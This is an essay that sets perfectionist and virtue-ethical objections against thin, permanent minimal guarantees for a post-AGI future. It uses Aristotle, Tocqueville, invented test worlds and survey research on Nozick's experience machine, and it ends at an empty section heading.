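# Would minimal guarantees for the future permit degraded lives? The perfectionist and virtue-ethical objection

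## What would a minimal guarantee for the future promise, and what would it leave open?

A minimal guarantee for the future is a permanent promise that certain terrible things will never happen to people, or that people will always have certain basic things. National constitutions and human rights treaties already contain such promises, including bans on torture and slavery. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want a short list of them to cover all of humanity and every later generation. They want agreement on it before, or soon after, AI systems can do most of what people do. The list would fix only the minimum, and people in the future would decide the rest.

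One objection to these lists draws on the view, held by Aristotle and his successors, that some ways of living are better than others, whatever the people living them feel or want. A society could keep every promise on the list while its members spend their lives in drugged pleasure, have nothing worthwhile to do, or repeat the same customs for a million years. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows a fault in the lists. If it does, the next problem is to write a better list that people with different ideas of a good life would accept.

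Here, a *thin floor* means a short list of permanent minimum guarantees that takes no side on what makes a life good. It could include a promise that nobody will starve. A *thick guarantee* is one whose wording relies on a view of what a good human life contains. A promise that everybody will have meaningful work is thick, because somebody has to decide which work is meaningful.

### Why promise anything now?

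*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the widely held view about the far future as being that we should wait, since later generations will know more. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The risk of waiting is *lock-in*, an event after which values or institutions become very hard to change. If lock-in comes early, the people who waited will have had no say.

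*Carving up the future* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that decisions about advanced AI will be made quickly and in ignorance, as when Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them in 1494, but with consequences on a far larger scale. The two countries agreed on a dividing line within fifteen months of Columbus's return in March 1493. Their negotiators had no maps of the new lands, only accounts of a single voyage to the Caribbean, and Columbus himself insisted that he had reached Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of where that line fell. The post lists possible occasions for similar decisions about AI, including an international convention, AI companies handing internal control to their own systems, and the United States nationalising those companies.

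Few people would take part in negotiating any of this. The post was written in the hope that negotiators short of time will borrow existing wording, and its best example is the first Geneva Convention. A Swiss businessman came upon the aftermath of a battle and wrote a book with concrete proposals. A Swiss general and a Geneva welfare society took up the proposals, and a committee of five then organised an international conference. This is one success picked in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many other drafts were ignored, though a draft takes little effort to write.

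Lock-in can also happen gradually. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) imagines a world government that is secure for only ten years. It uses those years to secure twenty more, and the twenty to secure forty, until its rule has no foreseeable end. MacAskill also warns that the whole world might commit to only a few minimal norms, and that those norms might lead step by step to a much deeper lock-in. So a minimal guarantee is not safe to fix for ever just because it is short.

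Another, more hopeful reason to act early is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. The forum user finm (2026), in a post introducing Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, gives insurance as the classic example. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only before the lightning strikes. A guarantee of subsistence plausibly works the same way, since people will agree to it more readily while any of them might turn out to need it. The Forethought paper is about deals over future resources, though, and it proposes safeguards for them: proof that the parties understand the deal, a cap on the share of future resources they can stake, and a way to void agreements that were clearly misconceived at the time. The last safeguard is in tension with a promise that is supposed to be permanent.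 *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the underlying difficulty. The prospect of radical change gives people their reason to make agreements beforehand, but it also makes those agreements hard to write.

### What belongs on the list?

*Carving up the future* offers four futures that it expects nearly everyone to want to rule out:

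- immortal sadistic dictators
- forcing people to live for ever against their will
- a "stagnant monoculture everywhere forever"
- minds that their designers have built to lie about whether they are suffering

Of the four items, only the stagnant monoculture might have no victims, because its people could be healthy, safe and fond of their customs. A cruel dictator has victims, as does a rule that nobody may die, and a mind that has to hide its pain is itself a victim. Anyone who wants to forbid the monoculture therefore needs a further reason. One possible reason is caution, since a world with a single culture and no new ideas is badly placed to discover its own mistakes. Someone can accept that without any view about the good life. Another possible reason is that variety and development are good in themselves, but this is a view about the good life, which a thin floor by definition does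 not take. The post gives no reason for including the monoculture, so either reading is possible. It does concede that some of the four items may be less universal or obvious than they look.

The main argument for keeping a floor thin is that people agree more easily about disasters than about flourishing. Almost every moral and religious outlook condemns extinction, mass suffering and the permanent loss of control over one's own future. A description of a good future must also cover matters such as work, family, worship and how far people should alter their own minds, on which these outlooks disagree. A commenter on the forum post *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* makes the same point and calls it an empirical claim, so evidence about what people value could count against it. Moral fallibility also supports a thin floor, because many beliefs that people held with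 confidence a few centuries ago now look monstrous, and a permanent document that makes few moral claims leaves less room for such mistakes.

A minimal guarantee that only rules out disaster settles very little about the future. Many possible futures contain no catastrophe, and the lives in them differ about as much as lives can.

### A specimen floor

To see what a thin floor leaves open, it helps to have one written down. The following *specimen floor* is an invention for illustration and nobody's actual proposal:

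1. Humanity survives.
2. Nobody suffers torture or slavery.
3. Everyone has enough to live on.
4. No single ruler holds power permanently.
5. Anyone may leave their community.

The first clause rules out only extinction. Niki Dupuis, a forum user who works on technical AI safety, calls survival "a very low bar", since humanity could survive while extreme suffering continued forever. The second and third clauses deal with the worst of that suffering, at least among people. "Enough to live on" here means food, shelter and medical care, so the standard is bodily need rather than anyone's idea of a worthwhile life.

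The fourth clause permits kings, parties and even dictators, as long as their rule can end. It is meant partly to protect people from cruelty and partly to keep later choices open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy after AGI as one way to avoid forcing civilisation onto one path. The fifth clause lets people leave a community they hate without requiring an outsider to judge whether the community is good.

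None of the five clauses mentions friendship, knowledge, art, work or truth. The specimen also omits the ban on monoculture, because part of the dispute is whether a floor may contain one.

### Three futures that keep every promise

The **pleasure world** satisfies all five clauses of the guarantee. In it, a brain implant keeps its owner in intense, steady delight from early adulthood until death. Machines feed the owners, treat their illnesses and raise the next generation, so humanity survives and everyone's basic needs are met. The implant is voluntary. Anyone can ask the machines to switch it off and then join a settlement of people who live without one, though hardly anyone asks. Nobody tortures or enslaves anyone, and there is no permanent ruler because there is hardly any politics.

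People in the **idle world** are awake and sociable. They eat well, travel, play games and gossip. Machines do everything that matters. They cure the sick, settle disputes, make the discoveries and write the music that people listen to. A young woman who decides to study medicine learns that no patient will ever need her, because a machine will always diagnose them sooner and better. Several competing systems run public affairs, and voters can replace any of them, so the fourth clause holds. Everyone has plenty, nobody is in bondage, and a person who dislikes one town can move to another.

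People in the **unchanging world** work, marry, raise children and hold festivals. Every inhabited planet has the same language and way of life. The newest song and the newest theorem are both ten thousand years old. No law forbids novelty, but people are comfortable and have lost interest in it. Citizens chosen by lot govern for a year at a time. People know of torture, slavery and want only from old books. Anyone may leave their community, which is all the fifth clause literally requires, but they will find the same songs and festivals wherever they go.

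A longer thin list would not obviously change these results. All three worlds could let people die when they choose, and none needs minds that lie about suffering. Of the four bans in *Carving up the future*, only the ban on monoculture clearly excludes one of these worlds, the unchanging one. Someone who thinks that lives or culture in these worlds are poor by an objective standard would call each of them a *degraded future*, meaning one that satisfies every clause of a thin floor but is still poor.

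### What makes a life good?

Whether that label is fair depends on what makes a life good, and philosophers disagree about this. According to *hedonism*, only pleasure makes a life go well for the person who lives it. In *desire theory*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, though many versions count only what the person would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. In *objective-list theory*, well-being consists of several goods, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and usually pleasure, which benefit a person even if they don't desire them.

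*Perfectionism* is a wider family of views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) defines it by the claim that some activities, states and relationships are good in themselves, and not because people desire or enjoy them. In politics, the word also covers the view that the state may promote such goods. Perfectionists can ask both what makes a life excellent and what benefits the person living it. The answers may differ, since an excellent life might require sacrificing one's own well-being for others. Perfectionists need not believe in a single best way to live, because some goods, such as friendship and understanding, may be impossible to rank. But they hold that some ways of living have no value for human beings, even when people embrace them fully.

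The encyclopedia distinguishes two versions of perfectionism. *Human-nature perfectionism*, which descends from Aristotle, identifies the good with the development of capacities central to human nature, such as reason. Its defenders have to say which capacities are central and why developing them is good. *Objective-goods perfectionism* identifies goods without appealing to human nature. The philosopher Derek Parfit described it in terms of "the best things in life", and considered the claim that a change can be for the worse if it destroys one of those things, even when it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. Defenders of this version have to explain why some things are goods and others are not.

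*Virtue ethics* starts from character. In Aristotle's version, living well means exercising virtues such as courage, justice and practical wisdom over a whole life, so a person who has the virtues but never acts on them is not living well.

The table gives the verdict that a typical holder of each view would reach.

| View | Pleasure world | Idle world | Unchanging world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Excellent, and the best of the three | Good as far as people enjoy it | Good unless the sameness bores people |
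| Desire theory | Good for those who want this life above others | Good except for those who want to be needed | Good if people want what their culture offers |
| Objective-list theory | Poor: one good in abundance, the others missing | Mixed: friendship remains, important achievement mostly goes | Fairly good lives, with no discoveries in them |
| Human-nature perfectionism | Very poor: the central capacities lie unused | Poor, unless people develop their capacities for their own sake | Mixed: people use their capacities, within fixed limits |
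| Objective-goods perfectionism | Very poor: almost all the best things are gone | Depends on whether great works by machines count | Old excellence survives and nothing joins it |
| Virtue ethics | Not living well, since people do nothing | Poor: few occasions call for courage or judgement | Possibly good, if people still use judgement and not only habit |

Even people who reject hedonism disagree about the unchanging world, because a judgment about the lives in it need not match a judgment about its culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some perfectionists believe great achievements in art and science have a value beyond any effect on human lives. Such a perfectionist could grant that everyone in the unchanging world lives well and still think that the world has lost something of great importance.

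## What exactly is the objection?

The complaint that a society can be safe and well fed and still fail its members is more than 2,300 years old. The earliest versions, which are about Greek cities, already contain most of a modern perfectionist's objections to minimal guarantees.

### Aristotle against Lycophron

In *Politics*, Aristotle reached the objection through a dispute over who should hold power. The rich wanted power in proportion to wealth, and the poor wanted an equal share for every free-born man. He thought both sides had forgotten to ask what a city is for. If people had formed it to make money, the rich would be right, since someone who puts in one mina (a sum of silver) out of a hundred should not receive as much as the partner who puts in the other ninety-nine. But he argued that a city exists so that its people can live well, and that keeping them alive is not enough.

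Aristotle was arguing against Lycophron, a sophist (one of the professional teachers of the period), who had called law "a surety to one another of justice". On this view, people use law to guarantee that they will not wrong each other, and law is not meant to make anyone just or good. Aristotle replied that a community with no concern for virtue is a mere alliance, and differs from other alliances only because its members live close together.

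He supported this with several cases. The Etruscans and the Carthaginians had agreements about imports, promises to do each other no wrong, and written articles of alliance, yet nobody thought them citizens of one state. They had no common officials to enforce the promises, and neither side cared what kind of people the other's citizens were, as long as they kept the bargain. Building a single wall around Megara and Corinth wouldn't make them one city either, even if their citizens could intermarry. Nor would ten thousand people, among them a carpenter, a farmer and a shoemaker, form a city if they had laws against cheating but shared nothing except trade and mutual defence. Moving to the same place wouldn't make them a city if each went on treating his own house as a separate state.

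The cases show that closeness, numbers, trade and enforceable promises are not enough, even together. Aristotle thought the missing element was a shared life of families, religious rites and amusements, which grows out of friendship and has noble action as its purpose.

The specimen floor resembles Lycophron's view of law. Its clauses are sureties against extinction, cruelty, want, permanent rule and confinement, and a world with only those sureties would be a larger version of Aristotle's ten thousand traders. But Aristotle granted that protection and exchange are necessary for a state. Earlier in the same work, he traced the state's origin to the bare needs of life and allowed that mere life may have something noble in it, provided its evils are not too great. His cases also concern what counts as a state, so a defender of thin floors can agree that a floor creates only an alliance and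 reply that it was never meant to create more.

### Pigs and shepherds

A complaint in Plato's *The Republic Book II* sounds similar but is different. Socrates imagines a city that people form only because nobody can meet all their own needs. It starts with four or five men who supply food, houses, clothes and shoes, and grows to include smiths, merchants, shopkeepers and hired labourers. The citizens eat barley and wheat cakes, drink their own wine, sing hymns and live in peace to a good old age. Glaucon, one of the company, objects that they have no relish with their meal. Socrates gives them salt, olives, cheese and figs, and Glaucon retorts that this is how one would feed a city of pigs.

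When Socrates asks what he would prefer, Glaucon wants sofas, tables, sauces and sweets. He objects to discomfort, and the pleasure world would fully meet that objection. Socrates calls the simple city the true and healthy one. He says the luxurious city has a fever and will soon go to war for its neighbours' land. But painters, poets, actors and dancers first appear in the luxurious city, so an objective-goods perfectionist could side with Glaucon for their sake. People who call a minimal society fit for pigs may therefore mean that it is too austere, or that comfort is the wrong measure of a society. Only the second meaning belongs to the perfectionist objection.

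Alexis de Tocqueville, a French political writer who had travelled in the United States, made that charge in 1840 against a society with every comfort. In *Democracy in America*, he feared a new despotism that would "degrade men without tormenting them". It would govern a crowd of equal, isolated people, each absorbed in small pleasures, and would keep them safe, foresee their needs, help them to their pleasures and manage their main concerns. Tocqueville compared this government to a parent, except that a parent prepares children for adulthood and this government would try to keep them children. It would seldom force anyone to do anything, but it would restrict people with small rules until they had little use for their own judgement and resembled a flock of timid animals with a shepherd.

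Tocqueville thought such a despotism could exist alongside elections. It would then satisfy the specimen floor if people could also leave, which he does not discuss. He considered freedom in small things more necessary than freedom in great ones, because people feel subjection in small things every day and gradually give up using their will. A vote every few years does not restore the habit. Aristotle identified what a mere alliance lacks, and Tocqueville added an account of how safe and well-provided people could lose it.

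Tocqueville also expected this mild despotism to end. He thought people who had stopped governing themselves would choose their governors badly, so he called an elected despotism of this kind a "short-lived monster" that would soon give way either to freer institutions or to a single master. If he was right, the mild despotism is not a lasting future under the specimen floor. It ends in recovery or in a master whose rule would break the fourth clause if it became permanent. But his prediction assumes that the people are governed badly. Machines govern the idle world competently, so its people could lose the habit of self-rule without suffering the failures that he expected to bring the system down.

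His remedies were local bodies, voluntary associations, elected officials, a free press and strong courts. None of them requires a decision about what makes a life good. A person can therefore take a perfectionist view of the danger and still propose safeguards that a thin floor could include.

### The argument in steps

A modern version of the objection can run as follows:

1. Some lives and some cultures are poor by an objective standard, even when the people in them are content.
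2. A thin floor takes no side on what makes a life good, so none of its clauses has the purpose of excluding such lives or cultures.
3. A world could therefore keep every clause of a thin floor while most lives in it, or its culture, are poor.
4. A permanent guarantee for all of humanity ought to do something about futures of that kind.
5. So a thin floor is not good enough.

A hedonist rejects step 1 and so can reject the argument without disputing the other steps. Defenders of step 1 often appeal to the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users whatever experiences they choose. Step 3 is only a claim about what is possible, and the three test worlds illustrate it. The argument needs only one degraded future that a thin floor permits, even if the floor excludes others by accident. For example, a ban on monoculture adopted out of caution would exclude the unchanging world.

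Most of the difficulty is in steps 4 and 5, because "not good enough" can mean three things. It can mean that the floor is *incomplete*, because it does not describe everything humanity should aim for. It can mean that the floor is *unjust*, because people who fix permanent terms for others wrong them by promising so little, so that the terms are unfair or have no rightful authority. Or it can mean that the floor is *harmful*, because adopting it makes degraded futures more likely.

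These conclusions are independent of each other. A law on smoke alarms is incomplete as a housing policy, but it is neither unjust nor harmful. A floor could treat people unjustly even if, by luck, they all had very good lives. And fair terms could have unintended bad effects.

### A floor is not a ceiling

The natural reply is that a floor sets a minimum and leaves people free to rise as far above it as they like. A building code that requires fire exits and safe wiring allows ugly houses without recommending them. In the same way, the specimen floor permits both the pleasure world and a world of scholars, gardeners and devoted parents. The proposal in *carving up the future* is consistent with this reply, since it combines its bans with advice to focus on good decision-making processes instead of particular outcomes.

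The theory in *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) supports the reply. It separates the question of which future would be best from the question of which institutions are most likely to lead to a good one. Reasonable people disagree about whether the best future contains abundant pleasure, austere virtue or something nobody has yet thought of. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government can help people discover better futures and correct mistakes without first settling that disagreement.

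The reply to the charge of incompleteness is to accept it, since the floor is incomplete by design. The charge still serves as a warning to anyone who would sign on to the floor and think the job finished. Aristotle criticized the rich and the poor on similar grounds, because he thought each side mistook a part of justice for the whole. The warning has some practical importance if the people signing are negotiators in a hurry.

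The charges of injustice and harm are harder to dismiss, because people can be responsible for what they merely permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that every political society gives its members an *ethical environment*, which consists of the options open to them and the pressures that affect how they see those options. On this argument, a society that promotes no way of life still "countenances" the resulting environment, in so far as it could have decided otherwise. In the building code example, the people who wrote the code share responsibility for a town of ugly houses if a different code would have produced better houses at a reasonable cost. Whether one would have is a factual question, which the ugliness of the houses does not settle.

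So a perfectionist who wants to do more than argue that the floor is incomplete has to explain why permitting degraded futures makes it wrong to adopt the floor. There are at least three ways to try.

### Bridge one: degraded futures are likely

If people under a thin floor will probably drift into something like the pleasure world or the idle world, those who design the floor cannot treat those worlds as remote possibilities. One reason to expect this drift is Tocqueville's account of how people's judgement weakens when they stop using it. Another possible reason is that people may lose interest in everything else once they have signed a guarantee against disaster.

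To prove the objection, the perfectionist would have to show that the floor makes good futures less likely, or that some other guarantee would make them more likely without giving up much protection against catastrophe. Showing that the floor makes degraded futures more likely isn't enough, because that could happen only because humanity avoids catastrophe more often. Suppose that without a floor, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and degraded and good futures have a 40% chance each. With a floor, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4%, and the other two rise to 48% each. A degraded future is then eight percentage points more likely, but so is a good one. Tocqueville offers a mechanism, but neither he nor Aristotle offers a comparison like this.

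Goldstein and Salib give a reason to distrust confident predictions of drift. They point out that Karl Marx saw real tendencies in early industrial society, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted that these would lead to a crisis. Instead, wages rose and political power spread, partly because democratic governments built welfare states that nobody could have described in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect the same institutions to keep working through the arrival of advanced AI.

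The historical record of liberal societies is good evidence about problems that people complain about. Workers strike and vote over low wages, for example. Markets also respond to what people choose, and Goldstein and Salib note that the standard theorems about market efficiency measure welfare by preference. In the pleasure world nearly everyone has what they prefer, so neither votes nor market choices would reveal a problem. The record is therefore weaker evidence against degraded futures with contented inhabitants than against miserable ones. It would be stronger evidence if people usually tired of idle comfort, which is a question for psychology.

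### Bridge two: permanence prevents correction

An ordinary law that turns out too weak can be an acceptable risk, because a later parliament can strengthen it. A permanent guarantee has to be strong enough from the start. Stagnation under a weak one might count as a catastrophe in its own right, for the same reason extinction does: nobody can undo it.

This argument depends on what is permanent. A floor of minimal guarantees can be permanent while everything above it stays open to change, so future people could add guarantees about education or art whenever they liked. To blame the floor, a perfectionist would have to find something in it that blocks such additions, such as a rule that nobody may ever amend the list. MacAskill's worry that a few minimal norms could lead step by step to a deeper lock-in would also support the objection, if someone could describe the steps.

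Alternatively, the degraded condition might perpetuate itself. People who have worn an implant since early adulthood may no longer want anything else, and people who have never made a serious decision may be unable to start. In that case, the people who set the floor did not make the condition permanent, but they passed up a chance to prevent that. This claim would require evidence that populations seldom recover from the condition by themselves, and Tocqueville himself predicted that they would either recover or fall under a master.

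Permanence also counts against the remedy. The introduction to a 1912 edition of Aristotle's *Politics* criticises him for treating the ideal state as a fixed type that people could know once and for all, when any ideal may later give way to a better one. A permanent guarantee built on a mistaken view of the good life would direct everyone towards the mistake, whereas a permanent floor would at least leave them free to avoid it. Anyone who accepts this reasoning therefore has a reason to want guarantees that people can revise, whether thick or thin.

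### Bridge three: a community owes its members more than protection

The argument closest to Aristotle is that if a political community owes its members help towards a good life as well as safety, it fails them as soon as it offers only the specimen floor. This argument does not depend on predicting what happens later.

A perfectionist would have to prove that this debt exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the step from perfectionist ethics to perfectionist politics as a natural presumption that other considerations can defeat, such as state neutrality and the fact that many of the goods in question require self-direction. Nobody can compel another person to form a friendship or develop a talent, though a government can help provide the conditions for both. Thomas Hurka observes in *Perfectionism* (2021) that a perfectionist's politics depends largely on which states of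 a person they count as good, and that counting autonomy among them favours liberty. A perfectionist who values autonomy might defend a fairly thin floor, arguing that people have to find the rest for themselves.

It is also unclear who would owe the debt. Aristotle held that a community aimed at the good life can exist only among people who live in the same place and intermarry. Humanity, spread over many countries or planets and thousands of generations, fails that test. It is more like the Etruscans and the Carthaginians, who owed each other only what their treaties required. A defender of minimal guarantees can use this point to argue for leaving the good life to towns, churches and families. A perfectionist can reply that those treaty partners had no common officials to enforce their agreements, while a worldwide guarantee presumably would. A body with the power to bind everyone forever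 looks more like a government than a party to a treaty. But enforcement is only one of the marks of a state that Aristotle listed, and humanity would still lack the shared life and the friendship.

Aristotle's own city is a warning about what can happen when a community promises flourishing. He concluded that those who contribute most to a society of noble actions should have the greater share in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998) explains that full citizens were a minority of the residents, that he defended slavery at length, and that he thought women needed male supervision. The work of slaves and artisans gave citizens the leisure to pursue the good life. The specimen floor's ban on slavery would have abolished this arrangement. A modern perfectionist can drop the exclusions, and most would, but the example shows why a community that promises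 flourishing also needs the floor.

### What has gone wrong, according to whom?

People accept step 1 for different reasons. Consider the young woman in the idle world who wanted to be a doctor and learned that no patient would ever need her.

An objective-list theorist would say that she is deprived, because important achievement is largely out of her reach. Other achievements, such as a hard climb or a well-made piece of furniture, could reduce the loss. On this view, the remedy is to supply more of the missing good.

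A human-nature perfectionist asks instead what she does with her abilities. If she studies medicine anyway, masters it and reasons well, she develops her nature whether or not anyone needs the result. But this standard may be demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone with extraordinary potential who reaches only a moderate level has not lived up to this kind of perfectionism, whereas a view based on objective goods can more easily accept a threshold of enough friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. A comfortable world of modest accomplishment could therefore meet the objective-goods standard but fail the human-nature one.

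A virtue ethicist may not think that mastering medicine in solitude is enough for a good life. Generosity requires people to help and courage requires dangers to face, and a student whose work can never matter to a patient has few occasions to practise either. The problem is how people act and what they become, so giving them goods will not fix it.

The theories also differ over who is to blame, which affects the charge of injustice. An objective-list theorist can describe the people of the pleasure world as victims, deprived of goods whose value they no longer notice. Many perfectionists believe people have a duty to themselves not to give up their whole lives to idleness and pleasure, so a person who accepts the implant has done something wrong as well as lost something. Those who set the floor might then say that the fault is not theirs. Aristotle would not have accepted this defense so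 easily, because he made moral education part of the lawgiver's task. The people of the pleasure world were raised by machines, among adults who had nearly all chosen the implant, so he would have asked who was responsible for teaching them to want anything else.

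## Why would a life of engineered pleasure count as a loss?

Everyone in the pleasure world feels wonderful, so anyone who calls their lives poor has to name something that matters besides how a life feels. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that something else does matter.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that can stimulate the brain to produce any experience. Its user floats in a tank with electrodes attached and feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Users choose their experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and leave the tank for a few minutes or hours to make each new choice. While inside, they believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.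 Nozick asks whether the reader would plug in for life.

Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave or cowardly, kind or cruel. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide" for that reason. Finally, the machine confines its users to a world made by people, and many want to stay open to something deeper.

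Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the tank lacks. A transformation machine would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wished to be. A result machine would produce any effect in the world that its users would have produced. He still found these machines disturbing, because they live people's lives for them. He suggested that perhaps people want to live their own lives, actively and in contact with reality.

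The argument against hedonism runs as follows:

1. If only experiences affect how well a life goes for the person living it, then a machine life with better experiences is better for that person than an ordinary life.
2. The machine life is not better for that person.
3. So something besides experiences affects how well a life goes.

Step 2 rests on people's reluctance to plug in, which a hedonist can call a mistake. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi warns against deducing that reality is valuable from the fact that most people value it. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that those who are indifferent to it are wrong. Buscicchi thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is good for them. This version fails if something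 else explains their reluctance better.

It is also compatible with desire theory. Most people want contact with reality, so a desire theorist can agree that the machine would be bad for them but good for the minority who want to plug in. Nozick rejected this reply in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. Objective-list theorists need this stronger claim to say that a willing user loses anything.

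### What is missing from the pleasure world?

The pleasure world differs from Nozick's tank in two ways. Its people know that an implant produces their delight and that they can have it switched off, so complaints about deception do not apply. Their experience also contains much less. A person in the tank has the experience of climbing mountains and falling in love, while a person with the implant only feels delighted, so complaints about emptiness apply with more force.

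For Aristotle, a life of engineered pleasure lacks the exercise of virtue. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he also argued that pleasure completes an activity, as when a musician enjoys playing well. The implant supplies the enjoyment without the playing. Aristotle anticipated Nozick's argument when he claimed that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind throughout life, however much they enjoyed the things that please children.

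According to Hurka's perfectionism, a life of engineered pleasure is a loss because it leaves central human capacities undeveloped. These are the capacities of the body and of theoretical and practical reason. People develop their reason by coming to understand the world and by forming and carrying out plans, but the owner of an implant learns little and attempts nothing. On a strict version of this view, the pleasure does not even partly make up for that, because pleasure does not perfect a human being.

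Objective-list theorists usually count pleasure as one good, but think a life of engineered pleasure lacks others, such as real friendship. Nozick's 1989 text illustrates why they think it matters that these goods are real. It describes an artist who is proud of his work, though the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His wife is secretly unfaithful and his children detest him. He never finds out, and his life feels splendid to him. Few people would want such a life for their children.

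A person can agree with hedonists that only experiences count and still find the pleasure world poor. Kraut (2024), in a manuscript for the Tanner Lectures, argues that the components of well-being are experiences of many kinds, including intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment. He connects this view with a reading of Aristotle on which the value of virtue lies in how a good person's inner life feels. A well-programmed tank could provide much of this variety, whereas the implant provides only one feeling. Critics could therefore object to the pleasure world even if they were wrong that contact with reality matters.

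### Is the refusal a bias?

Most people turn down Nozick's experience machine. In a survey reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of the 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students who read Nozick's 1974 scenario (84%) preferred reality. Their reasons were often irrelevant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused objected to something the scenario rules out, such as a breakdown of the machine, and 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing.

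A deeper worry is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and then offered a free swap. If only taste mattered, about half should have swapped, but only about 10% did. Anyone who enters the experience machine gives up a familiar life for an unfamiliar one, so the same bias could explain why people refuse, even if reality has no value.

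As a check, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard made the experience machine the familiar option in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), giving each version of the story to about 24 students. In the version reprinted in Buscicchi's *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (2021), a stranger explains that scientists have plugged the reader's brain into the machine by mistake. The reader can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to real life. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 13% chose reality when told that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, 50% when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 54% when told nothing about their real life.

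The prison result shows little by itself, because prison is a bad life on almost any theory. The Monaco result is more surprising, because leaving the machine offered both reality and luxury, and half the students still stayed. But with groups this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Reversing the story also makes the bias favour the machine. De Brigard has kept to his conclusion, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he names risk aversion as another possible cause of the reluctance to plug in.

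Basil Smith offered a rival explanation in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011). According to Weijers's summary in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Smith argues that people who refuse to leave a familiar life are rationally holding on to things of value, such as particular people and places. Smith surveyed a mixed group in two countries, so his sample was broader than De Brigard's. In one version, respondents who returned to reality would have to start afresh, and in another, they would find copies of everyone and everything they knew. The figure for the start-afresh version was 71%, compared with 59% for a similar version of De Brigard's. These are presumably the shares that stayed in the machine, since Weijers attributes the gap to Smith's heavier emphasis on starting again. Weijers accepts that the prospect of losing relationships may have made the bias in De Brigard's results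 look larger than it was, but thinks some bias remains.

In surveys he ran in 2012, Weijers tried to remove the distortions. He rewrote the scenario to deal with irrelevant worries, and asked some students whether they themselves should connect to the machine and others whether a stranger called Boris should. Of 82 students, 43 (52%) thought Boris should connect, about 18 percentage points more than the share who favoured connecting themselves. In another version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was the status quo, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. About 55% of 77 students favoured the machine in this version.

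That last change targeted status quo bias most directly, and it added only about two points. In a 2011 round with slightly different wording, it had added 12 points, raising the share from 48% of 93 students to 60% of 124. Asking about a stranger had a larger effect in 2012. It may have freed the students from fear and habit, as Weijers intended, but it may also have made them less demanding, since people sometimes accept comfort for others when they would want more for themselves.

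Weijers concluded that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states count. The nearly even split is awkward both for anyone who thinks the machine decisively refutes hedonism and for hedonists themselves, since nearly half the students chose reality for Boris even though the scenario made the machine life vastly more enjoyable.

Later results support Smith's emphasis on other people. In Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), 42% of 140 American online workers said they would accept a permanent place in a machine. The share rose to 68% of 101 in a version where all the respondent's family and friends had already entered machines of their own. A young adult in the pleasure world faces much the same choice, because nearly everyone she loves already has an implant. If she accepts one, she may do so because refusing would be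 lonely rather than because the implant is good.

### What happens when the pleasure is equal?

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that these surveys test the wrong thing. In Weijers's scenario, Boris has to choose between reality and far greater pleasure in the machine. A respondent who chooses the machine for him may still believe that reality is good for people, but that great pleasure is better. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism and finds support for it in De Brigard's results, where students were much more willing to stay in the machine if their real life was in prison than if it was in Monaco.

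Rowland made the real life and the machine life equally happy to isolate the value of reality. Boris had spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and half of his best experiences had come from each. The machine was perfectly safe, and he would forget having chosen. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said the real life was best for him. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine life safer or more pleasant.

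The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland left out the hedonist's answer, that the lives are equally good. Rowland had anticipated this and asked respondents to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 respondents wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

Another objection is what Buscicchi calls the *freebie problem*. Even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose the real life for Boris, because he loses no pleasure by it and there is a 1% chance that reality is good for him in some further way. The explanations make it unlikely that most of Rowland's respondents were hedging like this, but the objection is right that an equal-pleasure test cannot show how much people value reality. Surveys in which people must sacrifice something for reality are better evidence of that, and in those a large share of people give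 up reality instead.

### Tests closer to the pleasure world

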